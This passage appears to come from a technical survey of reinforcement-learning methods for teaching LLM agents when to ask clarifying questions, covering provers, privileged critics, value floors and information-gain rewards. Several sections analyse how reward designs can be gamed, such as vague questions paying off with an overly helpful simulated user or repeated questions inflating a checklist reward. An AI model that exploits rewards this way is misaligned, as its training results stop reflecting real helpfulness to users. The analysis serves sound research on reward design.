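| ArCHer | 0.918 | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Clear requests come with only one candidate on the list, so the agent can tell immediately whether to ask a first question. Deciding whether to ask a second or a third is harder.

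In all five seeds, the agent trained with GRPO asked at least one question about every ambiguous request in the test set. In one seed, however, it stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end of training, it answered after a single question on 84% of the requests that needed more than one.

This is weaker evidence for outcome training than it looks. GRPO made only 38 to 66 parameter updates in the whole run, probably because most groups of four attempts earned equal rewards, so there was little training that could have reduced asking. The results on the smaller development set also conflict with the test results. On that set, the share of ambiguous requests where the agent asked no question averaged 0.200, with a standard deviation of 0.447. Five seeds produce exactly these figures if four always ask and one never does.

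ArCHer asked too few questions on many of the harder requests, usually stopping one short. In one example, it narrowed eight candidates down to two and then guessed wrong. At that point a guess was worth 0, while another question was worth about 0.9 to an agent that used replies as well as ArCHer did. Accurate values for its own policy would have clearly favoured asking, so the critic probably estimated those values poorly. ArCHer was also still improving when its run ended.

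BACE starts with a warm-up that trains the chooser on forced comparisons. In 150 episodes, the trainer stops at every turn and plays out two branches, each twice. In one branch the agent answers at once, and in the other it asks one question and then answers. Like CLEAT's paired continuations, this guarantees that the agent tries asking. But it undervalues a question that helps only after further questions.

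In the example with eight candidates, suppose the first question leaves five, the second leaves two and the third leaves one. If the agent guesses uniformly at random among the remaining candidates, guessing immediately is worth −0.75, and asking one question before guessing is worth −0.70. The warm-up would therefore credit the first question with a gain of 0.05. An agent that asks all three questions before guessing earns 0.70, so the true gain from starting to ask is 1.45.

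The warm-up alone gave an average reward of 0.881. Reinforcement learning on outcomes, in which the chooser could ask repeatedly, then raised the reward to about 0.940 on every seed. This matches the reward from imitation, although BACE needs no oracle during this stage.

Unlike most agents, BACE has a program that works out from the replies which candidates remain and passes the list to the model and the chooser. In nearly every case, the trained chooser kept asking while more than one candidate remained. This fits the replay experiment on self-locking: when something reliable processes the replies, outcomes can teach an agent when to ask. It leaves open how well outcomes would teach an agent that has to keep track of the candidates itself.

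Even with this help, the chooser's values could collapse. In one shorter run, the median value of asking over answering on ambiguous turns fell from +1.12 to −0.08 in a single round of training. The chooser went from asking on 95% of those turns to asking on none, and over the next five rounds it asked on 21%, 84%, 0%, 4% and 68%. The rewards and the scripted user stayed the same throughout. Because the chooser always takes the option with the higher value, a small error in two nearly equal values can make it start or stop asking on many turns at once. The full-length runs, however, all ended with almost identical decisions.

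The results on self-locking and on the shopping game are compatible if the effect of training depends on the model's starting ability. Before training, Qwen scored 10 out of 100 on the three-attribute task, and its u on MediQ was about 0.15. In the shopping game, u was about 0.63 before training and higher after imitation. The shopping game's replies are also easier to use. "It's the one on the left" rules out candidates, while a preference between two items only hints at several hidden weights. Asking and answer use therefore seem to improve together when replies are easy to use and to limit each other when replies are hard. The models in both studies had 7 to 14 billion parameters and date from 2024, so a current frontier agent may start well above the level at which weak asking and weak answer use limit each other.

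### Questions the agent never tries

An agent may also fail to learn to ask because it almost never asks, even if a question would score well. Suppose the agent chooses between asking, with probability q, and guessing. The average training pressure towards asking is then proportional to

$$q(1-q)\left[u(1-p)-c\right].$$

The bracket is the difference in step value between asking and guessing, and the factor in front depends only on how often the agent tries each option. In the two-file case with a penalty of 0.1 for asking, suppose an agent uses nine replies in ten but asks only once in 1,000 attempts. Asking is worth 0.35 more than guessing, but the pressure towards asking is only 0.00035. For an agent that uses three replies in ten and asks half the time, asking is worth only 0.05 more than guessing, but the pressure is 0.0125, about 36 times as large.

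Bonuses for good questions don't solve this by themselves, because a bonus such as the one in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* gives no signal when a rollout contains no question. AREW has the same limit, because it has no question to credit when an attempt contains no informative one.

A trainer can tell the two problems apart by making the agent ask and scoring what follows. If the scores are high, the agent only needs to try asking more often. If they are low, more attempts may just teach the agent to stop asking, and the trainer has to improve either the agent's questions or its use of the replies.

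The main obstacle for the untrained model in the shopping game was that it rarely asked for clarification. Given only the conversation and the candidates, it asked no question on 73.9% of ambiguous test requests. It asked something on 51.9% of the clear ones, but most of its questions were offers, such as whether to add the item to the cart. In the 960 development episodes, Khebour and Krishnaswamy counted only six first replies that asked which item the user meant.

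A different prompt changed this without any training. When told to consider first whether the request was ambiguous, the model asked about all but 16.5% of the ambiguous requests, but it also asked about 78.6% of the clear ones. Imitating 150 episodes taught it almost perfectly when to ask a first question, but it found the right item on only 33% of the requests that needed two or more questions. Imitating the full training set raised this to 88%. Getting the model to ask was much easier than teaching it to reach the right answer over several exchanges. All the reinforcement learning runs began after imitation, so they don't show whether training on outcomes alone would have taught the model to ask regularly, given the few real questions it asked at the start.

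The agent has to ask something every round in preference estimation, so a lack of attempts can't explain the results there. Self-locking in this task concerns which question the agent asks.

### Useful steps in failed attempts

A good question may also go without credit because the attempt that contains it fails later. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *PGPO* that when only success earns a reward, every step of a failed attempt has a return of zero. Some training methods credit an action by comparing it with actions that other attempts took from the same state, but among failed attempts this comparison can't separate a useful step from a harmful one. In training runs on ALFWorld, the text game of household chores, they found that this credit did not vary among actions that failed attempts took from the same state.

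Over many attempts, a good question still earns credit from the successes that follow it, but on a hard task with few successes this can take a very long time.

Zheng and colleagues' method, PGPO, gives each state the average return of all attempts that passed through it, and credits steps that lead from a state with a low average to one with a high average. A question in a failed attempt could then earn credit if other attempts succeeded from the state it led to. On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PGPO succeeded on 93.0% of familiar task types, compared with 90.2% for the method PGPO builds on.

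Like Choudhury's grouping of trajectories, PGPO depends on exact matches between states, so it would be harder to use with free-text questions and replies. Its state values are also averages over the agent's own attempts, so the state after a reply has a value of zero if the agent never succeeds from there. PGPO can credit a good question when an attempt fails by bad luck, but not when the agent never uses the answer.

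Outcome training may also reduce the need for questions by making agents better at recovering from mistakes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on multi-turn coding tasks. The reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. The trained model chose a better next step than the original in 46.8% of ordinary states, but in 67.3% of states just after an error.

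Their tasks don't involve clarification questions, but the result bears on the choice between asking and guessing. An agent that can repair a wrong guess has, in effect, a higher p, so it has less reason to ask first. Asking less often is reasonable when the agent is writing code it can rewrite, but dangerous when it is deleting files nobody can restore, unless its training also included mistakes it couldn't repair.

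## Does scoring steps under a different policy help?

If a question scores badly only because the agent in training mishandles replies, the trainer could have a second agent finish the task after the question. The second agent would be a prover, an idea Setlur and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, where the agent has no one to ask.

### Provers in mathematics

The combined score for a step adds the advantage under the prover μ, weighted by α, to the policy's own step value:

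$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

A step can then receive credit even if the policy always fails later. A separate model, the process advantage verifier, is trained to predict the prover's advantages, so the prover doesn't have to run while the policy trains.

In mathematics, the strongest available model works poorly as the prover. A strong prover solves the problem whether the policy has written a useful line or one that merely restates the problem, so both lines have an advantage of about zero. A very weak prover fails after either line, which again gives zero. In a toy task where the policy had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens, the bonus helped only when the prover's strength was intermediate.

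Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the policy improves under an idealised training update. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps the policy takes, and falls when the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite ways. Neither condition requires the prover to solve problems better than the policy does.

Their usual prover is best-of-K, which samples K solutions from the policy itself and keeps the one that a grader scores highest. With a perfect grader, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K, where Q is the policy's success rate after the step. This is the same formula as for *Math-Shepherd*'s hard label. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time after a good step and 1% after a bad one, best-of-4 widens the gap from 0.04 to 0.15. If the rates are 60% and 40%, best-of-4 narrows the gap from 0.20 to 0.10, and best-of-32 almost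 eliminates it. In search with a 2-billion-parameter model, best-of-4 worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

The 2024 experiments used Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the older MATH benchmark. Beam search with the combined score was over 8% more accurate than sampling whole solutions and ranking them with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, adding the bonus raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards, and training needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples to reach a given accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for the 9-billion-parameter policy.

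Prover rewards failed in a later test on a harder problem. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find paths through star-shaped graphs, using their own implementation because no official code was available. Prover rewards worked on small graphs, where the untrained model already succeeded about 20% of the time. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, the model never succeeded before or after training.

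Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers built from two models that solved about 65% and 85% of these large graphs. The provers gave non-zero advantages to about 50% and 60% of steps, yet the policy often degenerated into repeating the same characters or words. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the policy. Training with outcome rewards alone succeeded once they added graphs with five branches of five nodes to the training set. The experiment covers only one small model and one kind of puzzle, but it shows that a prover can give many steps non-zero advantages without helping the policy learn. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) is one newer paper that still uses process advantage verifiers as a point of comparison.

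### A prover for the two-file question

In the two-file case, with a question cost of 0.1, a policy that uses one reply in ten values asking at 0.45 and guessing at 0.5. A prover that uses nine replies in ten values asking at 0.85 and guessing still at 0.5. The combined score favours asking when

$$-0.05+0.35\,\alpha>0,$$

so any α above 1/7 is enough to reverse the ranking.

The problem with strong provers in mathematics doesn't necessarily arise here. A strong prover can supply a missing line of algebra, but it can't work out which file the user means if nothing in the conversation or the folder indicates it. Even a perfect prover scores asking at 0.9 and guessing at 0.5, so a stronger prover gives a clearer signal. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result. Setlur and colleagues tested provers on mathematics problems, which have no hidden user intent.

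The reasoning also fails in some cases, most obviously when the prover knows what the user wants. A prover whose prompt says that the user wants the March draft deleted will delete it without asking, since a question would bring a 0.1 penalty and no benefit. A related problem appears in self-distillation, where a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen extra information. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that richer hints make the informed copy's reasoning shorter and more confident. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the resulting "imitation gap", in which a student copies actions that make sense only with information it doesn't have. An agent that imitated an informed prover would learn to delete files confidently without knowing which one the user wants deleted.

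A prover that asks its own questions causes a subtler problem. Suppose the policy opens the folder instead of asking. The prover takes over, asks on the next turn and still earns 0.85, so opening the folder scores as well as asking. The prover's scores penalize only the deletion, because that is the step that makes asking useless. That may be enough in a short task, but in a long one the policy could take many reasonable-looking steps based on the wrong interpretation, each of which the prover could still repair with little loss of reward.

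Step values can also mislead when the prover, the separate policy that generates the rollouts, is better at the task than the policy being trained. If the prover can infer the right file from the folder's history, investigating will score higher than asking. Training on those scores then discourages the weaker policy from asking a question it needs to ask.

Best-of-K, the recommended prover in mathematics, is an especially bad choice for this task if its grader is told which file the user wants. At least one of four random guesses is right 94% of the time, so best-of-4 ranks asking below guessing once the penalty for asking is deducted, as the hard label does. A grader given only the conversation would avoid this problem, but it could not tell which guess was correct.

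A prover for clarification questions should therefore be better than the policy at using replies and no better at acting without them. Zou and colleagues came close to testing such a prover when they had a rule or a stronger model process the replies, but they didn't train an agent on prover scores.

Some newer systems permanently assign the two jobs to different models. In *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026), an "asker" learns to question the user while a fixed "solver" writes the database query, so the asker's outcome reward depends on how well the solver uses the replies. One run with this reward failed to sustain its improvements in clarification before it crashed. This suggests that a separate solver doesn't guarantee a useful signal, but a single crashed run is weak evidence and doesn't show whether the solver caused the failure.

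*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) states that such a solver's final answer must make near-optimal use of the conversation. The expected outcome reward then equals the total value of information of the questions, up to a constant and a small error. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* also scores questions with a different model, but it uses a frozen model's predictions instead of rollouts. CLEAT uses only the current agent's rollouts.

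### Asking before the agent can use the reply

A prover can push the policy to ask questions that it can't yet use. In the two-file case, let q be the probability that the policy asks and u its answer use. Its real expected reward is

$$J=0.5+q\,(0.5u-0.1).$$

At u = 0.1 and α = 1, asking gets a combined score 0.30 higher than not asking, but each extra question lowers the real reward by 0.05. This loss is worthwhile only if practice raises u. For an agent that asks half the time, a one-point rise in u, measured in percentage points, offsets a five-point rise in q. Once u passes 0.2, asking also scores higher in the agent's own rollouts. If u stays at 0.1, users answer more questions and get worse results.

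On longer tasks, the prover may also help the policy learn to use the user's reply. With the prover, a plan that fits the reply can earn credit even if the policy later carries it out badly, so the bonus rewards using the reply as well as asking for it. The prover adds little in the two-file task, where the deletion immediately shows whether the agent followed the reply.

How the trainer adds the prover's advantages determines whether they change anything at all. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that paying the policy A^μ at every step preserves the best policy, whichever prover μ supplies the advantages. The proof rests on an identity:

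$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The policy's total step reward differs from its original expected reward only by J(μ), which doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising one also maximises the other.

Scoring steps under a prover brings back the original problem if the trainer credits a question with all the prover advantages that follow it. In the two-file case, suppose the prover always asks and uses nine replies in ten, so its state value is 0.85. Guessing then has a prover advantage of 0.5 − 0.85 = −0.35, and asking has an advantage of zero. But once the reply arrives, the prover would succeed 95% of the time and the policy only 55%, so the policy's next step has an average advantage of −0.40. The total for asking is therefore −0.40, which is 0.05 worse than guessing, the same gap as in the policy's own rollouts.

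Setlur and colleagues score each step by the policy's Q plus a bonus, which is that step's own prover advantage. If the policy asks a question and then mishandles the reply, the bonus for the question doesn't fall, so it can favour a question that the policy can't use. The guarantee from Jia and colleagues doesn't cover this version. If something keeps the policy's u low, the bonus can keep the policy at a worse reward indefinitely.

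Rewarding every step with the prover's Q is even worse. Jia and colleagues construct a task where the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward. Q measures how promising the whole situation is, so a step that achieves nothing still earns a high reward if the prover can succeed afterwards. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies on the Q of strong provers, the policies learned only to rephrase the problem. In an office, the equivalent would probably be an agent that keeps asking harmless questions, because the prover could still finish the job after each one.

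A trainer could reduce α once the policy's own rollouts favour asking, and check real rewards along the way. Setlur and colleagues leave open how to choose a good prover automatically as the policy changes, but suggest that training the two together might work.

### A critic that sees the hidden solution

A trainer can also give the scorer information that the agent lacks, instead of changing who finishes the task. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that work with a simulated human collaborator. Its benchmark, ColBench, covers backend programming and web page design. The agent has to produce code or a page that matches what the collaborator wants. The collaborator knows the reference solution and answers the agent's questions over several turns.

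The method trains a critic that is also given the reference solution. The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task to give the messages in the more successful conversation a higher total score. The agent then proposes several messages at each turn, the critic ranks them, and the agent learns to prefer the higher-ranked half to the lower-ranked half. Only the critic needs the reference solution, so the trained agent works without it.

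Llama-3.1-8B trained this way succeeded on 40.4% of the programming tasks, compared with 34.4% for the best competing multi-turn training method, and matched GPT-4o. This is good evidence that hidden information helps assign credit in conversations where asking matters, but it isn't evidence for provers, because the critic learns from an ordinary agent's conversations. The reference helps the critic detect that a question concerns a missing detail, but doesn't show how well a better agent would have used the reply.

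Ranking messages with knowledge of the user's intent could also hide the value of a question. Suppose the agent in the two-file case proposes four questions, two deletions of the March draft and two of the May draft. If the user wants the March draft deleted, a critic that scores messages accurately, on the assumption that the agent will use replies well, ranks the March deletions first, the questions next and the May deletions last. Two questions then fall in the better half and two in the worse half, as they also do when the user wants the May draft deleted. The rankings therefore don't favour asking on balance, even though asking is worth 0.4 more than guessing. A programming task with many unstated details is less prone to this problem, because the agent is unlikely to guess all of them correctly.

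Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, use hidden information more cautiously. Their critic predicts the reward from the history h and some privileged information z, such as the correct answer, and training subtracts the prediction from the reward:

$$\widehat{A}=R-V(h,z).$$

This leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as z doesn't depend on the agent's next token, given the history. An intent that the simulator fixes in advance meets this condition, but the user's reply to a question doesn't meet it when the agent is still deciding whether to ask.

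Suppose an agent asks half the time, follows every reply, and deletes the March draft whenever it guesses. An ordinary critic predicts 0.7, so asking, which earns 0.9, has an advantage of 0.2. A critic that is given the user's intent predicts 0.95 when the user wants March deleted and 0.45 when the user wants May deleted. The advantage of asking is then −0.05 for March and 0.45 for May, which still averages 0.2. The average is also unchanged for an agent that uses replies poorly, so using the critic this way can reduce noise but can't correct a low score for a question.

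Reducing noise is still useful because it takes many rollouts to distinguish the value of asking from the value of guessing. Venkatraman and colleagues found that the privileged critic beat both an ordinary critic and GRPO's group average in all four of their experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model. It improved most over the ordinary critic on Sudoku, where the agent filled in one cell per turn and the critic saw the solved grid. None of the tasks involved a user. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) also sped up training by showing the critic the reference answer, but accuracy on a separate mathematics test peaked earlier, a sign of overfitting to a small training set.

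### A floor under the value of asking

The most direct remedy would be to keep the estimated value of a question from falling below the value of its answer. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for robots. In its example, a robot has to replace a control board in an unfamiliar appliance. It must look at how the cables are connected before it unplugs them, because it can't see the arrangement afterwards, and what it sees becomes useful only hundreds of steps later.

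Let a be an action that brings an observation, and consider a decision n steps later. Let U₀ be the expected value of the best choice at that point without anything learned since the action, and let b be the improvement that the observation makes possible. With discount factor γ, their bound is

$$Q^{*}(h,a)\ge \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{rewards before the decision}]+\gamma^{n}U_0}_{\text{value without the observation}}+\gamma^{n}b.$$

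The bound holds because Q* is the value of the best possible plan, which is worth at least as much as continuing the exploratory behaviour until the decision and acting optimally from then on. At the decision, an optimal agent that uses everything it has observed does at least as well as one that ignores some of it, which is a simple case of Blackwell's result. The right-hand side is at most the value of exploring until the decision and then using only some of the observations, so it can't exceed Q* when the quantities are exact.

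For the two files, ignoring discounting, the best choice without the reply is worth 0.5, the reply adds 0.5, and asking carries a penalty of 0.1, so the floor is 0.9. This is the true value of asking when the agent is ideal, and it doesn't depend on the current agent's u. During training, the estimated value of asking would move towards the higher of the usual target and the floor.

We can compute b from archived attempts, without running new ones in which the agent doesn't ask. Strauss and colleagues propose learning the value of each choice from the archived attempts, then hiding the observation from the recorded history. The observation's value is how much more the best choice is worth with it than without it. They also search over which later observations to hide. This lets two observations that help only in combination both earn credit, and when several observations repeat the same information,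 it credits the earliest.

The guarantee no longer holds when these quantities are estimated. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value tends to select an overestimate, and so does searching for the most favourable set of later observations. Taking the higher of the target and the floor adds more upward bias. Suppose a question is useless, with asking truly worth 0.4 and guessing worth 0.5. If the usual target is exact and the estimated floor is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, the higher of the two values averages 0.55. Training would favour the useless question even though the floor estimate is right on average.

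The question can also get too little credit. If the agent opens the March draft immediately after the user's reply, the history still shows the user's choice even when the trainer hides the reply. Strauss and colleagues recognise this problem. It could be common in agent conversations because agents often restate what the user has told them.

The floor also carries the same risk as a strong prover. It bounds Q*, the value under ideal play, so a language model trained towards it could start asking questions long before it can use the replies well. Strauss and colleagues had not yet implemented the estimator or the floor. Their pilot experiment, which used ordinary PPO for training, tested a way to retrieve memories in a small grid world.

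## Do rewards for informative questions produce good asking?

Provers, informed critics and value floors all change how a trainer estimates the value of a question. A more direct remedy is to reward the agent as soon as the user replies, in proportion to how much the reply reveals. The agent then gets credit for a good question even if it later fails the task. But it may also learn to ask unnecessary questions, because a reply can be informative without improving any decision. In CLEAT's tests, guidance by information gain worked worse than guidance by the agent's own values.

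### What a reply changes

The methods differ in which model's probabilities they measure, and of what. Wang et al., in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, train search agents with a method called IGPO. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), a later method that builds on it, IGPO rewards each turn by the change in the policy's own probability of the correct answer, and the last turn receives the outcome reward. This avoids the heavy computation of rollout estimates, because calculating that probability only takes a pass over text the trainer already has.

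Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, look at what the agent does next. Let y₁ to y_L be the tokens of the agent's next action, h the history and o the reply. The question earns

$$r=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\log\pi(y_k\mid h,o,y_{<k})-\log\pi(y_k\mid h,\varnothing,y_{<k})\Big],$$

where ∅ is a placeholder that reads "No information found". This needs no correct answer, because it measures only how much the reply changed the agent's behaviour.

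A third approach computes the reward with a frozen copy of an earlier model. *CIGPO* (2026), a method for agents that read evidence over several turns, does this so that the reward doesn't drift as the policy learns. CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, does the same for clarification questions.

The two-file case shows how much these choices matter. Suppose asking carries no penalty, and the reply raises the frozen scorer's probability of the right file from 0.5 to 0.95. The question then earns, on average:

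| Measure | u = 0.1 | u = 0.9 | Agent always reads the reply backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGPO: agent's probability of the right file | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.50 |
| InfoPO: log-probability of the agent's next action | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Frozen scorer: log-probability of the right file | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Advantage over guessing in the agent's own rollouts | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.50 |

IGPO's reward exactly matches the advantage from rollouts because the deletion comes straight after the reply. It therefore gives an agent that rarely uses the answers it gets as little credit for asking as rollouts do. The two methods differ on longer jobs. If the agent completes the rest of the job only half the time, rollouts halve the question's advantage, while IGPO's reward stays the same.

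InfoPO's reward shrinks much faster as answer use falls, roughly as u²/2. (Kong and colleagues rescale the rewards within each group of attempts, which restores some of the size.) It also pays most for a reply that the agent reads backwards with complete confidence. Kong and colleagues prove that an agent can't succeed without collecting some of this reward. With M equally likely intents and a success rate of at least 1 − δ, the total must be at least

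$$\log M-h(\delta)-\delta\log(M-1),$$

where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. For two files and 90% success, that comes to 0.37. But the agent that always deletes the wrong file collects 0.69, so information of this kind is necessary for success without being sufficient.

The proof also treats ∅ as the agent's average behaviour over all possible replies, but the actual placeholder is a specific sentence. A reply such as "Sure, go ahead" may reveal nothing and still lead to a different next action than "No information found" would. Kong and colleagues report that the wording of the placeholder makes little difference. Despite these weaknesses, InfoPO beat GRPO-based methods by 14% to 16% across tasks that included intent clarification and the ColBench programming problems.

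The frozen scorer has the opposite weakness. It gives the same reward whether or not the agent can use the reply, much as a strong prover would.

### A clarifier that learned to ask less

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to ask questions. A fixed agent handles customer-service tasks from τ-Bench, and after each tool call a 1.7-billion-parameter "clarifier" may ask the user a question. The clarifier's reward is the change in its own log-probability of a written statement of the user's goal, averaged over the statement's tokens. The reward is zero if the clarifier doesn't ask. A needless exchange tends to make the goal statement harder to predict, so the reward is usually negative.

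This reward is easy to exploit if the simulated user is too helpful. If the user explains everything in reply to "Could you tell me more?", a vague question earns as much as a precise one. Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a simulated user that reveals information only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

Training cut the clarifier's calls from 4.2 to 1.3 per task, which is good evidence that rewarding informative questions does not have to increase the number of questions. The evidence on task success is weaker. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, success was 15.4% without a clarifier, 14.9% with the untrained one and 17.8% with the trained one. The trained clarifier's gain over no clarifier is about two of the 115 retail tasks and one or two of the 50 airline tasks.

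The same agent had little more to gain, since it succeeded only 18.0% of the time even when it received the user's full intent at the start. All the missing information together raised its success rate by 2.6 points, so even perfect questions would have had a low value in its rollouts. The same trained clarifier helped the strongest agents more, adding 4.3 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 6.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. This fits the idea that a question's value depends on which agent uses the reply.

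Rewarding the log-probability after the reply, without subtracting the log-probability before it, lowered success by 5 points, to 12.8%. This is puzzling because the trainer compares several candidate questions from the same history, so the amount subtracted is the same for all of them. Removing it should leave every advantage unchanged, unless the two versions scored silence differently. The gap may therefore reflect variation between training runs more than the change in reward.

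### CIGAsk and the ambiguity bonus

CIGAsk trains a model to answer questions about company accounts in the PACIFIC benchmark, where about 16% of requests leave out something the model needs, such as the year. A simulated user knows what each request meant. The outcome reward is F1, here the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. CIGAsk adds two other rewards to it.

The information payment compares the frozen scorer's log-probability of the correct answer y* with and without the user's reply. With q for the question the model asked,

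$$\mathrm{IG}=\log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{*}\mid h,q,o)-\log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{*}\mid h,q,\varnothing).$$

The question stays in the history both times, so the gain comes only from the reply. Suppose the model asks "Which period are you asking about?", and the reply raises the scorer's probability of the right figure from 0.1 to 0.6. The gain is log 6, or about 1.8. CIGAsk limits gains to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies them by 0.3.

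The second payment depends on whether the benchmark labels the request as ambiguous:

| | Model asks at least once | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

A model that can't see the label has to judge how likely the request is to be ambiguous. If that probability is a and the question changes nothing else, asking rather than staying silent is worth

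$$0.6a-0.3(1-a)=0.9a-0.3,$$

which is positive once a exceeds one third. A larger bonus wouldn't move this threshold. GRPO's division by the standard deviation might, because it can make the 0.6 at stake on an ambiguous request count no more than the 0.3 at stake on a clear one. The threshold would then approach one half.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* tests each payment separately on a 7-billion-parameter model:

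| Reward | F1, all requests | F1 after asking | Asks, ambiguous | Asks, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Outcome and information gain | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Outcome and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity bonus produced most of the asking. The information reward could hardly have done so, because CIGAsk subtracts from each question's reward the average for all questions asked in the group of attempts at the same request. This favours questions that are more informative than the group's average, with no net push towards asking. If only one attempt in the group asks, its reward equals the average and has no effect. With five attempts per request and an asking rate of 8.7%, only about 6% of groups would contain two or more attempts that ask.

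The bonus also produced needless questions. Clear requests far outnumber unclear ones, so with both rewards, about 60% of the requests the model asked about were clear. F1 doesn't penalize these questions. If each question were as bad for the user as a 0.2 drop in F1, the information reward alone would do as well as the full method.

How much needless asking the bonus causes seems to depend on the model. With the same recipe, Gemma-2-9B responded with questions to 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. For Zephyr-7B, the rates were 71.2% and 4.4%. These models may have been better at recognising ambiguity.

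All the results come from single training runs, and chance seems to affect them. Adding information gain raised F1 from 0.683 to 0.736, but the model asked questions on only about 5% of requests with or without it, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from requests where it asked nothing. F1 also varied erratically with the size of the bonus. With information gain included, F1 was 0.736 with no bonus, 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3 and 0.703 with 0.5. Differences of 0.05 between rows of the table are therefore weak evidence. The evidence that the bonus increases asking is much stronger, since every size tested raised the rate of asking on ambiguous requests to at least 68%.

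That rise is more striking because the model asked no questions when tested before reinforcement learning, even though it had already practised on about 1,300 example conversations with clarification. The tests always used the model's most likely output, whereas reinforcement learning sampled more varied attempts, some of which probably contained questions for the bonus to reward.

Prompting alone did not produce good asking. Telling the untrained model to always ask first lowered its F1 from 0.312 to 0.177. When it could choose whether to ask, it asked on 41.0% of the clear requests but only 32.9% of the ambiguous ones. The drop in F1 when it had to ask suggests that this model's own rollouts would also have scored asking below answering, though poor questions may explain as much of the drop as poor use of the replies.

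A 3-billion-parameter version trained with the ambiguity bonus but not the information reward learned to ask about as often as one trained with both, but its F1 after asking fell to nearly zero. Adding the information reward fixed this. For a weak model, a bonus for asking may need a second reward that favours questions with useful replies.

### Frozen scorers and unreliable users

Replacing the frozen scorer with the current policy lowered CIGAsk's F1 from 0.795 to 0.607 and its rate of asking on ambiguous requests from 87.3% to 23.3%. That is worse than leaving out the information reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* attributes the drop to a reward that changes whenever the policy does.

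But IGPO, InfoPO and Deng's clarifier all use the model being trained to score replies, and all three report gains. Deng and colleagues saw the average reward rise steadily without a collapse. One failed run shows that a scorer that changes during training can be dangerous, but it isn't evidence that such scorers usually fail.

A frozen scorer can also go out of date, as Huang and colleagues found with their frozen controller. This matters less in CIGAsk, where the reward is used only to rank questions against each other.

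A poor simulated user does more obvious harm because, as with rollouts, wrong replies make good questions score badly. CIGAsk worked almost as well with a 7-billion-parameter model playing the user as with GPT-4o. But with a 3-billion-parameter model, F1 fell to 0.677, and the share of ambiguous requests on which CIGAsk asked a question fell to 46.2%. The smaller model's reply fitted the user's intent in only one of the eight ambiguous requests checked. In one of the others, it answered "Fiscal Year 2019" when the user meant the change between the first two quarters.

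### Rewards that overpay for asking

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, reward questions against a checklist. Their benchmark, AskBench, removes details from ordinary questions or adds false claims to them, and lists what the model must ask about or correct. In training, another model reads each message and assigns a reward:

| Message | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
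| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the list | +0.8 |
| Asks about the whole list | +1.0 |
| Last turn: correct answer | +1.0 |
| Last turn: wrong answer | −1.0 |
| Last turn: still asking | −2.0 |

If the trainer adds up these rewards over a conversation, an irrelevant question followed by a wrong answer earns −1.8, which is better than the −2.0 for answering immediately. Asking about two missing details in separate questions earns a total of 1.6, while asking about both in one question earns 1.0. The rule doesn't require each question to cover a new detail, so asking about the same one twice would also raise the total.

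Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report better accuracy and more efficient conversations. Every training request had something wrong with it, so answering at once was usually a mistake, and the limit on turns restricted how many rewards the model could collect. The same reward would suit an office agent poorly if most of its instructions were clear. AskBench does at least count the conversations in which the model asks an unnecessary question after settling everything on the list.

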